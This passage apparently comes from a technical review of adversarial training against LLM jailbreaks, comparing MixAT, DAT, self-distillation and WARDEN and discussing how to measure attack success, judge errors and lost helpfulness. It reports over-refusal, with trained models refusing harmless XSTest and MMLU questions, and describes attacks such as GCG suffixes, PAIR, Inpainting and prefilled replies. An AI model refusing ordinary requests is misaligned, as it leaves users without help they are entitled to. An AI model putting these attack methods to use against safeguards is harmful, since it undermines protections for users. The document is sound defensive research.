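The researchers compared MixAT with two simpler methods. PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases as they are, with no embedding attack. DualAT alternates between batches of unperturbed paraphrases and batches of plain requests with perturbed embeddings. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, the three perturbation sets are

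$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{PAP-AT}}=\mathcal{R}(x),\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{DualAT}}=\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\{x+\delta:\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\},\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

DualAT covers one ball in embedding space around the plain request, plus isolated points. MixAT covers a ball around every paraphrase, and also the one around the plain request, because some of its training batches contain plain requests.

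### Results on six models

The table gives the worst-case ASR in per cent on 40 HarmBench requests. The attacks were plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Model | No further training | PAP-AT | DualAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100.0 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 70.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
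| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 67.5 | – | 12.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 52.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0 | 85.0 | – | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 7.5 | – |

MixAT had a far lower worst-case attack success rate than CAT, whose rate was 67.5% or more on all six models. MixAT's rate was still at least 20% on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the paper's summary reports it as below 20%. On Mistral 7B trained with MixAT, the success rate was 40% for GCG, 25% for PAIR and 22.5% for TAP.

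Training on paraphrases alone made Qwen2.5 32B more vulnerable. Its compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 10% to 17.5%, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. With MixAT, both rates were zero.

MixAT also protects against rewordings from methods it did not train on. PAIR's success rate was 10% or lower on every model except Mistral 7B, although PAIR is similar to PAP, which MixAT did train on. Both produce natural-language rewordings and often use similar pretexts. In a larger test on Zephyr 7B, which used 240 requests and left out GCG and human-written jailbreaks, the worst-case ASR was 6.7%. TAP, PAIR and GCG prompts developed against other versions of Zephyr succeeded on at most one request in 40 when tried on MixAT models.

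Suffix attacks are the main remaining weakness of MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests after MixAT, a higher rate than after CAT. The slower version of MixAT, which adds GCG suffixes to 10% of the harmful training examples, reduced this to 2.5%. The rest were split evenly between paraphrases and plain requests. Training perturbed the embeddings of all the harmful examples.

As with CAT, quantisation may make the results look better than they are. Without it, the worst-case ASR of the MixAT version of Zephyr 7B was 22.5% instead of 15%, and PAIR's success rate was 12.5% instead of zero.

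### How much each ingredient contributes

The gap between DualAT and MixAT on Zephyr 7B is only three requests out of 40 at the default settings. Stronger evidence comes from runs in which Dékány and colleagues varied the share of batches that used paraphrases. The table shows some of the resulting ASRs in per cent. With no paraphrases, both methods reduce to a short CAT run, which had a worst-case ASR of 75%. With only paraphrases, DualAT is the same as PAP-AT.

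| Share of paraphrase batches | MixAT, worst case | DualAT, worst case | DualAT, PAIR | DualAT, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| 30% | 10.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 |

The last row isolates the effect of the embedding attack, because both models trained only on paraphrases. Perturbing the paraphrases' embeddings reduced the worst-case ASR from 31 requests to five, and GCG's successes from 22 to one. The perturbations therefore protect against GCG's suffixes even when the model never trains on a plain request.

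Paraphrases are just as important. Using them in only a tenth of the batches reduced the worst-case ASR from 75% to 22.5%. Raising the share further had no consistent effect on MixAT, whose worst-case ASR ranged from 5% to 22.5% and was lowest at a share of 60%.

DualAT was more sensitive than MixAT to the share of paraphrases. It was weak against PAIR with few paraphrases and against GCG with many. Averaged over the nine mixed settings from 10% to 90%, its worst-case attack success rate (ASR) was 38%, compared with 14% for MixAT. DualAT runs fewer embedding attacks than MixAT at the same share, but this cannot explain the whole difference. With 10% paraphrases, DualAT runs 90% as many embedding attacks as MixAT and still had twice the worst-case ASR.

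Dékány and colleagues suggest that MixAT covers more of the space of possible attacks. To support this, they used a separate language model to convert several versions of a harmful request into vectors. The perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original request and closer to the GCG prompts. This comparison used only a few prompts, so the training runs are much better evidence.

The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. A static version of MixAT computed every attack once, against the base model. In the paper's detailed results, this raised the worst-case ASR from 15% to 25% on Zephyr 7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. PAP generates paraphrases without searching for weaknesses in the model, so the loss of robustness probably comes from embedding perturbations that no longer fit the model. This suggests that a trainer can generate the text once, using little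 compute, and recompute only the perturbations.

MixAT makes models refuse more harmless requests, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* likewise describes its gains as often coming with reduced effectiveness. A developer can adjust this trade-off after training. MixAT stores its changes in LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, so multiplying their product by a constant strengthens or weakens the training's effect:

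$$W=W_0+\lambda AB.$$

On Zephyr 7B, values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of general ability. Above 1, the model refused too often.

### DAT: starting from the harmful answer

MixAT's paraphrases all come from one list of persuasion strategies, so they cover only some of the ways to word a request. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) obtains more varied prompts by working backwards from the answer with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary chat model writes from left to right. The Inpainting attack relies on the same ability to fill in missing tokens.

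DAT builds its training set and trains on it as follows:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of the 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training set.
2. Have LLaDA write 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer.
3. Send each prompt to the model that will undergo training, and score the reply with StrongREJECT.
4. Keep the 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful replies, which gives 1,600 in total.
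5. Train with the modified version of CAT on these prompts, using 20 attack steps for Llama 3 8B or 40 for Qwen2.5 14B.

The prompt text stays fixed during training, while the perturbations adapt to the model. DAT is like MixAT in this respect, but uses a diffusion model instead of PAP.

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They compared it with the released version of MixAT that includes GCG suffixes. On Llama 3 8B, they also compared it with training on the diffusion prompts without an embedding attack. The table gives ASR in per cent.

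| Attack | Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | Llama 3 8B, DAT | Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | Qwen2.5 14B, DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| PAIR | 3 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 2 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unchanged request, 1,000 replies | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Inpainting | 77 | 23 | 32 | 75 | 14 |
| Worst case | 77 | 88 | 36 | 75 | 18 |

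Adding the embedding attack to the diffusion prompts stopped Best-of-N completely, although Inpainting then succeeded somewhat more often.

MixAT's results show how much a worst-case figure depends on the attacks tested. The version for Llama 3 8B had a worst-case ASR of 15% in its developers' evaluation and 77% here, almost entirely because of Inpainting. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it relies on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. This can only be part of the explanation, because 45% of the harmful examples used to train this version were natural-language PAP paraphrases, which were not tailored to the model. Another likely reason is that Inpainting uses 1,024 varied prompts, while the PAP test in *MIXAT* used ten persuasion strategies.

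#### Number and quality of the prompts

Training on more prompts per behaviour, and on more effective ones, made Llama 3 8B more resistant to Inpainting. One good prompt per behaviour protected the model slightly better than 16 bad ones, with attack success rates of 54% and 61% respectively.

A general increase in refusals does not seem to explain these differences. The model answered about the same share of harmless requests regardless of how many prompts Hu and colleagues used, and they adjusted for this share when comparing the 16 best prompts with the 16 worst.

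These figures are imprecise. The paper describes the model trained on the best 16 prompts as the DAT model from its main results, but reports its Inpainting success rate as 22% in one place and 32% in the other. This 10-point discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between 16 good prompts and 16 bad ones, but larger than the gap between one good prompt and 16 bad ones.

### Testing DAT on the kind of attack it trained on

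Diffusion-generated prompts appear in both DAT's training data and its hardest test. The training and test sets used different harmful requests, so the model could not have memorised the test prompts, but it may have learned to recognise LLaDA's style. DAT's advantage over MixAT also depends entirely on the Inpainting attack. MixAT with GCG had a lower ASR than DAT on three of the other four attacks for Llama 3 8B, and the two methods were about equal on those four for Qwen2.5 14B.

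A later test by other researchers helps to judge this objection. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) ran the same types of attack on the released DAT models, again with JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The table compares the attack success rates in their test with the original rates, in per cent.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original test | Llama 3 8B, re-test | Qwen2.5 14B, original test | Qwen2.5 14B, re-test |
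|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| PAIR | 8 | 38 | 0 | 35 |
| Best-of-N | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unchanged request, repeated | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inpainting | 32 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Worst case | 36 | 47 | 18 | 44 |

The re-test used a stronger version of PAIR than Hu and colleagues' test did. It succeeded on 70% of requests against the original Llama model and 92% against the original Qwen model, compared with 30% and 45% in the earlier test. DAT protected against PAIR, but less than it did against Inpainting. It cut PAIR's success rate by 46% on Llama and 62% on Qwen, and Inpainting's by 85% and 89%.

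The objection is therefore partly right. DAT also resisted Inpainting in an independent test, and some of the protection extended to rewordings from another source. But the protection was clearly strongest against the kind of prompt used in training, and a worst-case ASR of 44% to 47% is a more realistic estimate than the original figures. The re-test did not include MixAT, so it is unknown whether DAT or MixAT better resists this stronger version of PAIR.

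MixAT's own evaluation has a similar problem because it included attacks used in training. PAP was the source of the training paraphrases, and one version of MixAT was also trained on GCG. A fairer comparison would test both methods on paraphrases from a source that neither used in training.

### One refusal, and what follows it

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that DAT taught Qwen2.5 14B to refuse in almost always the same words. Of 100,000 sampled replies to plain harmful requests, 99.7% were identical. Compared with the original model, DAT raised the average log-probability per token of the model's own stock refusal by 4.0. It lowered the average for generic refusals written by the original model by 45.5, and for harmful answers by 105.8. These large reductions are consistent with Hu and colleagues' decision to remove the cut-offs that limited CAT's away loss.

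This narrow training matters when an attacker writes the opening of the reply. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the DAT model no longer refused directly. It usually stopped or repeated meaningless text, and occasionally complied. Broken text is harmless, so the model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) even though it has no sensible way to recover.

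Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), trains on attacks made of real text but has no fixed refusal as its target. The model in training, the student, answers an attacked prompt. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack and computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's answer. For Llama 3 8B, the teacher also receives an instruction to refuse. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on answers that a judge labels harmful. The student thus learns to stop complying partway through an answer, if the teacher would do so.

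On Qwen2.5 14B, five rounds of ASD gave a worst-case ASR of 14%. Two rounds applied to the released DAT model gave 1%, so text attacks and embedding perturbations can also work well in sequence. However, training and testing overlap even more than for DAT. ASD trains on GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, AutoDAN and Inpainting, which include nearly all the attacks in the test, although the requests differ. It also needs new text attacks against the current model in every round, which cancels much of the compute saving from embedding perturbations. The combined model refused more harmless requests than the DAT model did.

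### WARDEN: giving more weight to hard examples

WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, works as an addition to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. It finds the weighting of the harmful examples in a batch that gives the highest loss, and then minimises that loss. A limit $\rho$ on the KL divergence from equal weights stops the weighting from concentrating on a single example. For $B$ harmful examples with losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$, the objective is

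$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives difficult examples more weight. With eight harmful examples and $\rho=0.1$, a typical setting, one example can receive just under 30% of the weight if the others share the rest equally, compared with 12.5% in an ordinary average.

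One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model's weights. The other recomputes the best $\lambda$ at every training step with a quick one-dimensional search. The table gives the average ASR in per cent over four kinds of attack: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | Base method | No reweighting | WARDEN, learned $\lambda$ | WARDEN, recomputed $\lambda$ |
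|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3 | 0.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – |

The gains were largest where the base method had left the most weaknesses. On Mistral 7B with CAPO, the results depended heavily on how the method set $\lambda$. Keeping it fixed at 5 gave an average ASR of 53.6%, which is worse than no reweighting. The limit $\rho$ worked best around 0.1, and higher values made the model less robust, perhaps because training then focused on too few examples.

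Some of the improvement may come from over-refusal. The Zephyr 7B CAPO model with recomputed $\lambda$ answered fewer than half of 40 simple harmless requests, although the corresponding Mistral model answered 95%. Nobody appears to have compared WARDEN with ER-CAT, a variant of CAT by Fu and Wang that also leaves the attack unchanged.

The gains from adding reweighting to MixAT are too small to show that it helps. On Llama 3 8B, the whole difference is three successful GCG attacks out of 40 requests, and on Zephyr 7B it is even smaller. The comparison also used released models as baselines but newly trained models for WARDEN. The tests left out the rewording attacks PAIR, TAP, PAP and Inpainting. A developer who already uses MixAT or DAT would learn more from testing WARDEN against these than from repeating attacks that the model already resists.

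## Testing a trained model for robustness and lost helpfulness

The choice of test can change a model's apparent robustness as much as the training does. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues give PAIR's attack success rate against R2D2 as 60% in their table but 40% in their text, while *MIXAT* reports 7.5% for the same public model. Both groups used 40 requests from the start of HarmBench's test set and the same classifier, so the choice of requests probably explains little of the gap. PAIR's results also vary a lot between runs, as the three runs against one CAT model showed, and its strength depends on which language model rewrites the requests and how many attempts it gets. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure attack success, which makes their results hard to compare.

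### Several kinds of attack

A test should combine several attacks and report the worst-case ASR as well as the rate for each attack. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ requests and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{ASR}_a=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{ia},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s_{ia}.$$

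Attacks often succeed on different requests, so the worst-case ASR can be well above the ASR of the strongest single attack. If three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of the requests, the worst-case ASR is 60%.

Adding an attack can raise the worst-case figure but never lower it, so the figure is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Two worst-case figures are comparable only if they come from the same attacks with the same number of attempts. Leaving out even one attack can make the figure much too low. For example, inpainting broke a CAT model that had largely resisted everything else Hu and colleagues tried.

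On the evidence so far, a reasonable minimum set of test attacks is an optimised suffix, a fixed template, two methods that reword the request, prompts generated from harmful answers, and many scrambled copies of the request. At least one test should use an attack designed for the particular defence, because such attacks usually work better than standard ones.

The choice of harmful requests also affects how robust a model appears. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that common test sets consist mostly of short, single messages in English with a repetitive structure. They also warn that a model looks more robust than it is when the test requests resemble its training data. For example, R2D2's resistance to PAIR disappeared when the harmful requests came from XSTest instead of HarmBench. Some of the test requests should therefore come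 from a source not used in training.

### How many requests

Published test sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them to save computation. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate on $n$ requests, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

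This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when the rate is close to zero. The table shows it for three observed rates. All figures are percentages.

| Observed ASR | 40 requests | 240 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–8.8 | 0–1.6 | 0–0.4 |
| 12.5 | 5.5–26.1 | 8.9–17.3 | 10.6–14.7 |
| 50 | 35.2–64.8 | 43.7–56.3 | 46.9–53.1 |

A model with a true ASR of 7.2% would show no successes in 40 requests about 5% of the time, so a score of zero cannot rule out a rate near 7%. In *MIXAT*, for example, plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN all failed against the MixAT version of Zephyr 7B on the usual 40 requests, but when tested on 240 requests, at least one of them succeeded on 6.7% of the requests.

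Dékány and colleagues conclude that 40 requests are a good proxy for the full set, because the order of the models stayed the same. This is fair when models differ as much as the original Zephyr and its CAT and MixAT versions do. But 40 requests are too few to show that a model is safe, or to tell two good defences apart.

When two models are tested on the same requests, only the requests on which their results differ help show which model is more robust. Suppose an attack succeeds against the first model but not the second on five requests, and the reverse never happens. If the models were equally robust, a split this uneven, in either direction, would occur 6% of the time. With six such requests, it would occur 3% of the time. Many published differences between methods rest on fewer than six such requests.

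These calculations account only for random variation in which requests are in the test. Results also vary when an attack or the training is repeated. Beyer and colleagues recommend that each new test set include a small, fixed subset for trying out ideas, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. Similarly, a developer can compare settings on one set of requests and measure the chosen model on another.

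### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same prompt again and hope for a different reply. If each reply to a prompt has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a $p=2\%$ chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 18% after ten independent attempts and 64% after 50. Sampling only one reply per prompt would nearly always make such a model look safe.

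An average ASR does not show how the risk is distributed across requests. With an average of 10%, the model could always answer a tenth of the requests and never answer the rest, so trying again would gain the attacker nothing. Alternatively, every request could succeed a tenth of the time, so at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 65% of requests. For example, Fu and Wang report an average GCG success rate of 12.6% over five replies for the CAT version of Vicuna-7B. If the risk were the same for every request, at least one of the five replies would be harmful for 49% of requests. If the model always answered some requests and never answered the others, that figure would be only 12.6%.

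How random the model's replies are also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the system picks less likely tokens. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies to each GCG prompt from the MixAT version of Llama 3 8B at a range of temperatures. The average success rate hardly changed, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply grew as the temperature rose. A test at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most likely token, therefore underestimates the risk for a product that runs at a higher temperature. Reporting both measures shows the added risk that the average alone would hide.

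### Checking the judge

Most studies use a language model to decide whether a reply is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when the true success rate is low. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 5% of replies are really harmful, the judge will report

$$0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.03=6.9\%,$$

which looks close to the truth, but more than 40% of the replies it flags are harmless.

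False alarms matter more in worst-case figures, because a single one is enough to count a request as broken. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tried 727 prompts for each harmful request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would count about half of all requests as broken even if every reply were safe, assuming its errors were independent. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when two separate judge models both flagged the reply. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more harmful replies.

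*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that features of a reply that are unrelated to safety influence judge models' verdicts, and that the same judge can reach different verdicts on repeated runs. Larger judges were not always better, and judges that agreed more often with people were not necessarily harder to mislead. Carefully choosing a panel of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Someone should therefore read some of the replies. A practical rule is to read every reply the judge flags, which will be few if the model is robust, and a random sample of the rest. Xhonneux and colleagues found by reading replies that HarmBench's classifier had labeled several harmful answers as safe.

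Reading the answers is especially important for attacks that reword the request, because the new wording may ask for something less harmful. In PAP's version of the request to delete database tables, the user asks only for a safe, hypothetical example of how to test for the weakness. The model agreed to give one, and *MIXAT* lists this as a success. The attack succeeded only if the answer contained working code, and the agreeable opening does not show whether it did.

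Part of the difficulty is that these tests measure both how easily an attack can change the model's behaviour and whether the result is harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also study smaller problems with clearer success criteria, preferably on open models that others can retest. For example, researchers could test whether an attack can make the model output one fixed sentence, which a program can check without a judge. The result would be less informative about real harm, but two laboratories could agree on it.

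### Small details of the setup

An attack can also look weaker or stronger because of how someone implemented it. A chat model expects its input in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The input may also include a system message, which holds the developer's general instructions. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, the researchers ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this setup:

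| Setup | GCG ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | 77 |
| Default template in the Hugging Face library | 85 |
| Meta's template, weights rounded to 8 bits | 71 |
| No system message | 47 |

The model was the same in every row. The difference between the first and last rows is as large as the effect some papers claim for a defence.

Invisible characters can also affect the results. GCG tries to make the model begin its response with a particular string, and if that string differs from the model's usual output by one whitespace token, the search wastes effort correcting the difference. This mistake reduced GCG's success on Llama 2 7B by 28%. Other mistakes can overstate an attack's success. Some widely used versions of GCG let the search use control tokens or token sequences that no user could type, so the attacks they find may not work in practice. The researchers advise storing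 each attack as ordinary text and sending it to the model as a user would.

Anyone publishing an attack success rate should also report the template, system message, numerical precision and number of attempts. Developers should test the model in the form users will get, because quantisation changed the results for both CAT and MixAT.

### Embedding attacks as a test

A developer with access to a model's weights can also attack its embeddings directly. An attack with the same radius as in training tests whether training achieved its immediate aim. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their trained models resisted such attacks better than the original models.

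Without a radius limit, the attack broke every model trained in the study. A tester should hope for this result, because a failed attack could mean that the defence masks the gradients, making them too small or too misleading to guide an attack even though damaging inputs still exist. GCG then fails, and the model looks robust until someone tries an attack that does not use gradients. Researchers working on image classifiers mistook masked gradients for robustness many times.

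An unlimited embedding attack can replace the whole prompt with any vectors, so it should always force the target answer. If it fails, there is probably a problem with the gradients or the attack code, and a low GCG score is little evidence of robustness.

The check is helpful but not conclusive. Even if gradients lead an attacker to a solution far from the original prompt, they might be uninformative near it, where GCG chooses its token swaps. A test should therefore also include attacks that need no gradients, such as PAIR and Best-of-N.

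Ordinary users of a hosted model can send only text, so a successful embedding attack is weak evidence of the danger they pose. Embedding attacks are a threat when the weights are public. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so resistance to embedding attacks would not make an open model safe.

### Cheap substitutes for a full test

Running many attacks takes a lot of computation, so a quicker test that predicts their results would be useful. *Fast Proxies* offers much better evidence on this than the correlation from about four versions of Gemma. The researchers tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests, using GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, BEAST, AmpleGCG and human-written jailbreaks. They compared each model's worst-case ASR with its results on three quicker tests: sending the plain request, writing the opening of the model's answer, and attacking the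 embeddings.

The six attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 processor, or about 144 hours for each model. Plain requests and written openings took about one second each, and embedding attacks took about five, so each of these tests takes between five and 25 minutes per model.

Across six families of models, plain requests were the best way to rank the models by worst-case attack success rate (ASR), with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. Embedding attacks were better at predicting the size of the worst-case ASR, and at ranking the models when there were fewer than 50 requests.

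The number of requests matters because most models rarely answer plain harmful requests. If a model answers 2% of them, a test of 40 requests will show no harmful answers 45% of the time, in which case the developer can't tell it apart from a model that never answers. A test of 300 requests will show no harmful answers 0.2% of the time.

Even with enough requests, the plain-request test can fail to predict the worst-case robustness of adversarially trained models. On 240 requests in *MIXAT*, the CAT version of Zephyr answered 0.8% of plain harmful requests and the MixAT version answered 1.2%, but their worst-case rates were 56.2% and 6.7%. Both methods train directly on plain harmful requests, so both models do well on them whatever their other weaknesses. Both methods also train against embedding attacks, so testing with those attacks may be a poor predictor for the same reason.

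Quick tests are still useful for discarding weak versions of a model during development. Hu and colleagues used them to decide which of their models to test in full. But none of the six attacks in *Fast Proxies* resembles Inpainting, so a good result on a quick test is weak evidence that a model can resist that kind of attack.

### Harmless requests the model should answer

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so robustness results are hard to interpret without a measure of helpfulness. The next table combines results from *MIXAT*. The simple requests are 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". XSTest has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. For both sets, the table shows the percentage of requests answered. MT-Bench measures the quality of conversation, here out of 100, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

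| Model | Simple requests | XSTest | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | 100.0 | 98.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT (released) | 97.5 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 97.5 | 74.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 100.0 | 98.0 | 73.3 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 65.0 | 48.4 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (released) | 100.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
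| Llama 3 8B, paraphrases only | 100.0 | 84.4 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 85.0 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no defence | 100.0 | 99.2 | 85.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 92.5 | 52.4 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 90.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 | 75.6 |

MMLU hardly changes in any row, while the other three measures fall substantially. MixAT gave Llama 3 8B a much lower worst-case ASR than CAT did, but the model then refused or avoided 60% of the XSTest requests. R2D2 kept all of its MMLU score but refused most of the simplest requests. Xhonneux and colleagues read the replies themselves and found that R2D2 answered 42.5% of the same 40 commands, which is better than 30% but still poor for an assistant.

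Training on paraphrases without an embedding attack caused the least over-refusal on Llama 3 8B, except on simple requests, where LAT had a perfect score. It was also a weak defence, with a worst-case attack success rate of 70%.

#### How reliable these figures are

Over-refusal varies greatly between training runs. Dékány and colleagues trained the MixAT version of Zephyr three times with different random seeds. The models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests, although all three had a worst-case ASR of 12.5%. This spread is too wide to be explained by the size of the test, since the margin of error with 250 requests is only about five points in either direction. If two methods were each trained only once, a difference of 10 or 15 points is therefore weak evidence that one causes less over-refusal. Because MixAT runs are short, it may be worthwhile to train several times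 and keep the most helpful model. That model needs a new test on other requests, because part of its advantage will be luck.

Studies also report different scores for the same model before adversarial training. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest in *MIXAT* but only 66% in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The version trained with MixAT and GCG suffixes scored almost the same in both, at 47.6% and 45.6%. The same training therefore appears to lower the score by about 50 points in one paper and 20 in the other. The two groups may have scored partial or evasive answers differently, but neither paper settles this. A trained model's score is meaningful only when compared with the original model's score on the same test.

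A larger set of requests would give a more precise estimate, and is practical because each request needs only one reply. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends CoCoNot, which has 1,306 requests similar to those in XSTest. For a model that answers half of them, this reduces the margin of error from about six percentage points to three. The paper is more cautious about large sets written by language models, because they include ambiguous requests that a developer may want the model to refuse, such as how to write an email that resembles a phishing attempt.

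### Why multiple-choice scores miss the damage

Fu and Wang's replication of CAT showed the largest loss of helpfulness. Mistral-7B's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 91% to 16%, or to 12% with the original cut-offs. In *MIXAT*, by contrast, CAT barely changed Mistral-7B's MMLU score, which was 52.5% before training and 52.8% after.

The two groups used different versions of Mistral-7B and different training settings, so some of the contrast may come from the models. In *MIXAT*, the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 60.0 to 54.9, which suggests that Fu and Wang's version was worse. But the tests also measure different things. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without making it write anything, so the model can get full marks even if it would refuse the question in conversation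 or answer it badly.

The chat template makes this worse. Researchers normally use the template when they test a model's safety, but standard multiple-choice tests leave it out. Without it, the input looks like ordinary text to complete rather than a message from a user, so a model trained to refuse may not do so. A model can therefore appear very safe in one test and very capable in the other, even though no user could get both at once. Xhonneux and colleagues identified this as an error in earlier evaluations, since a real chatbot uses its template for harmless questions too.

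They then asked their models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on and counted the refusals:

| Model | No defence | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 20 | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 217 | – | 308 |

R2D2 refused 5.4% of the exam questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 3.8%, though few of the questions sound dangerous.

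The template affects scores as well. In *MIXAT*, using it lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but lowered the original Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%. The released CAT model's score rose slightly, from 54.8% to 55.2%. The template therefore reveals a large loss in R2D2 but almost none in CAT, whose damage shows up in XSTest and in written answers. A fair evaluation should use the template throughout and include tests in which the model has to write a reply.

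### Commands and polite requests

R2D2 tends to refuse blunt commands but answer polite requests. A developer can also test for this by writing each request, harmful or harmless, both as a command and as a polite question. Refusals should depend on the content of the request, because an attacker can get around refusals that depend on grammar by rewording the request.

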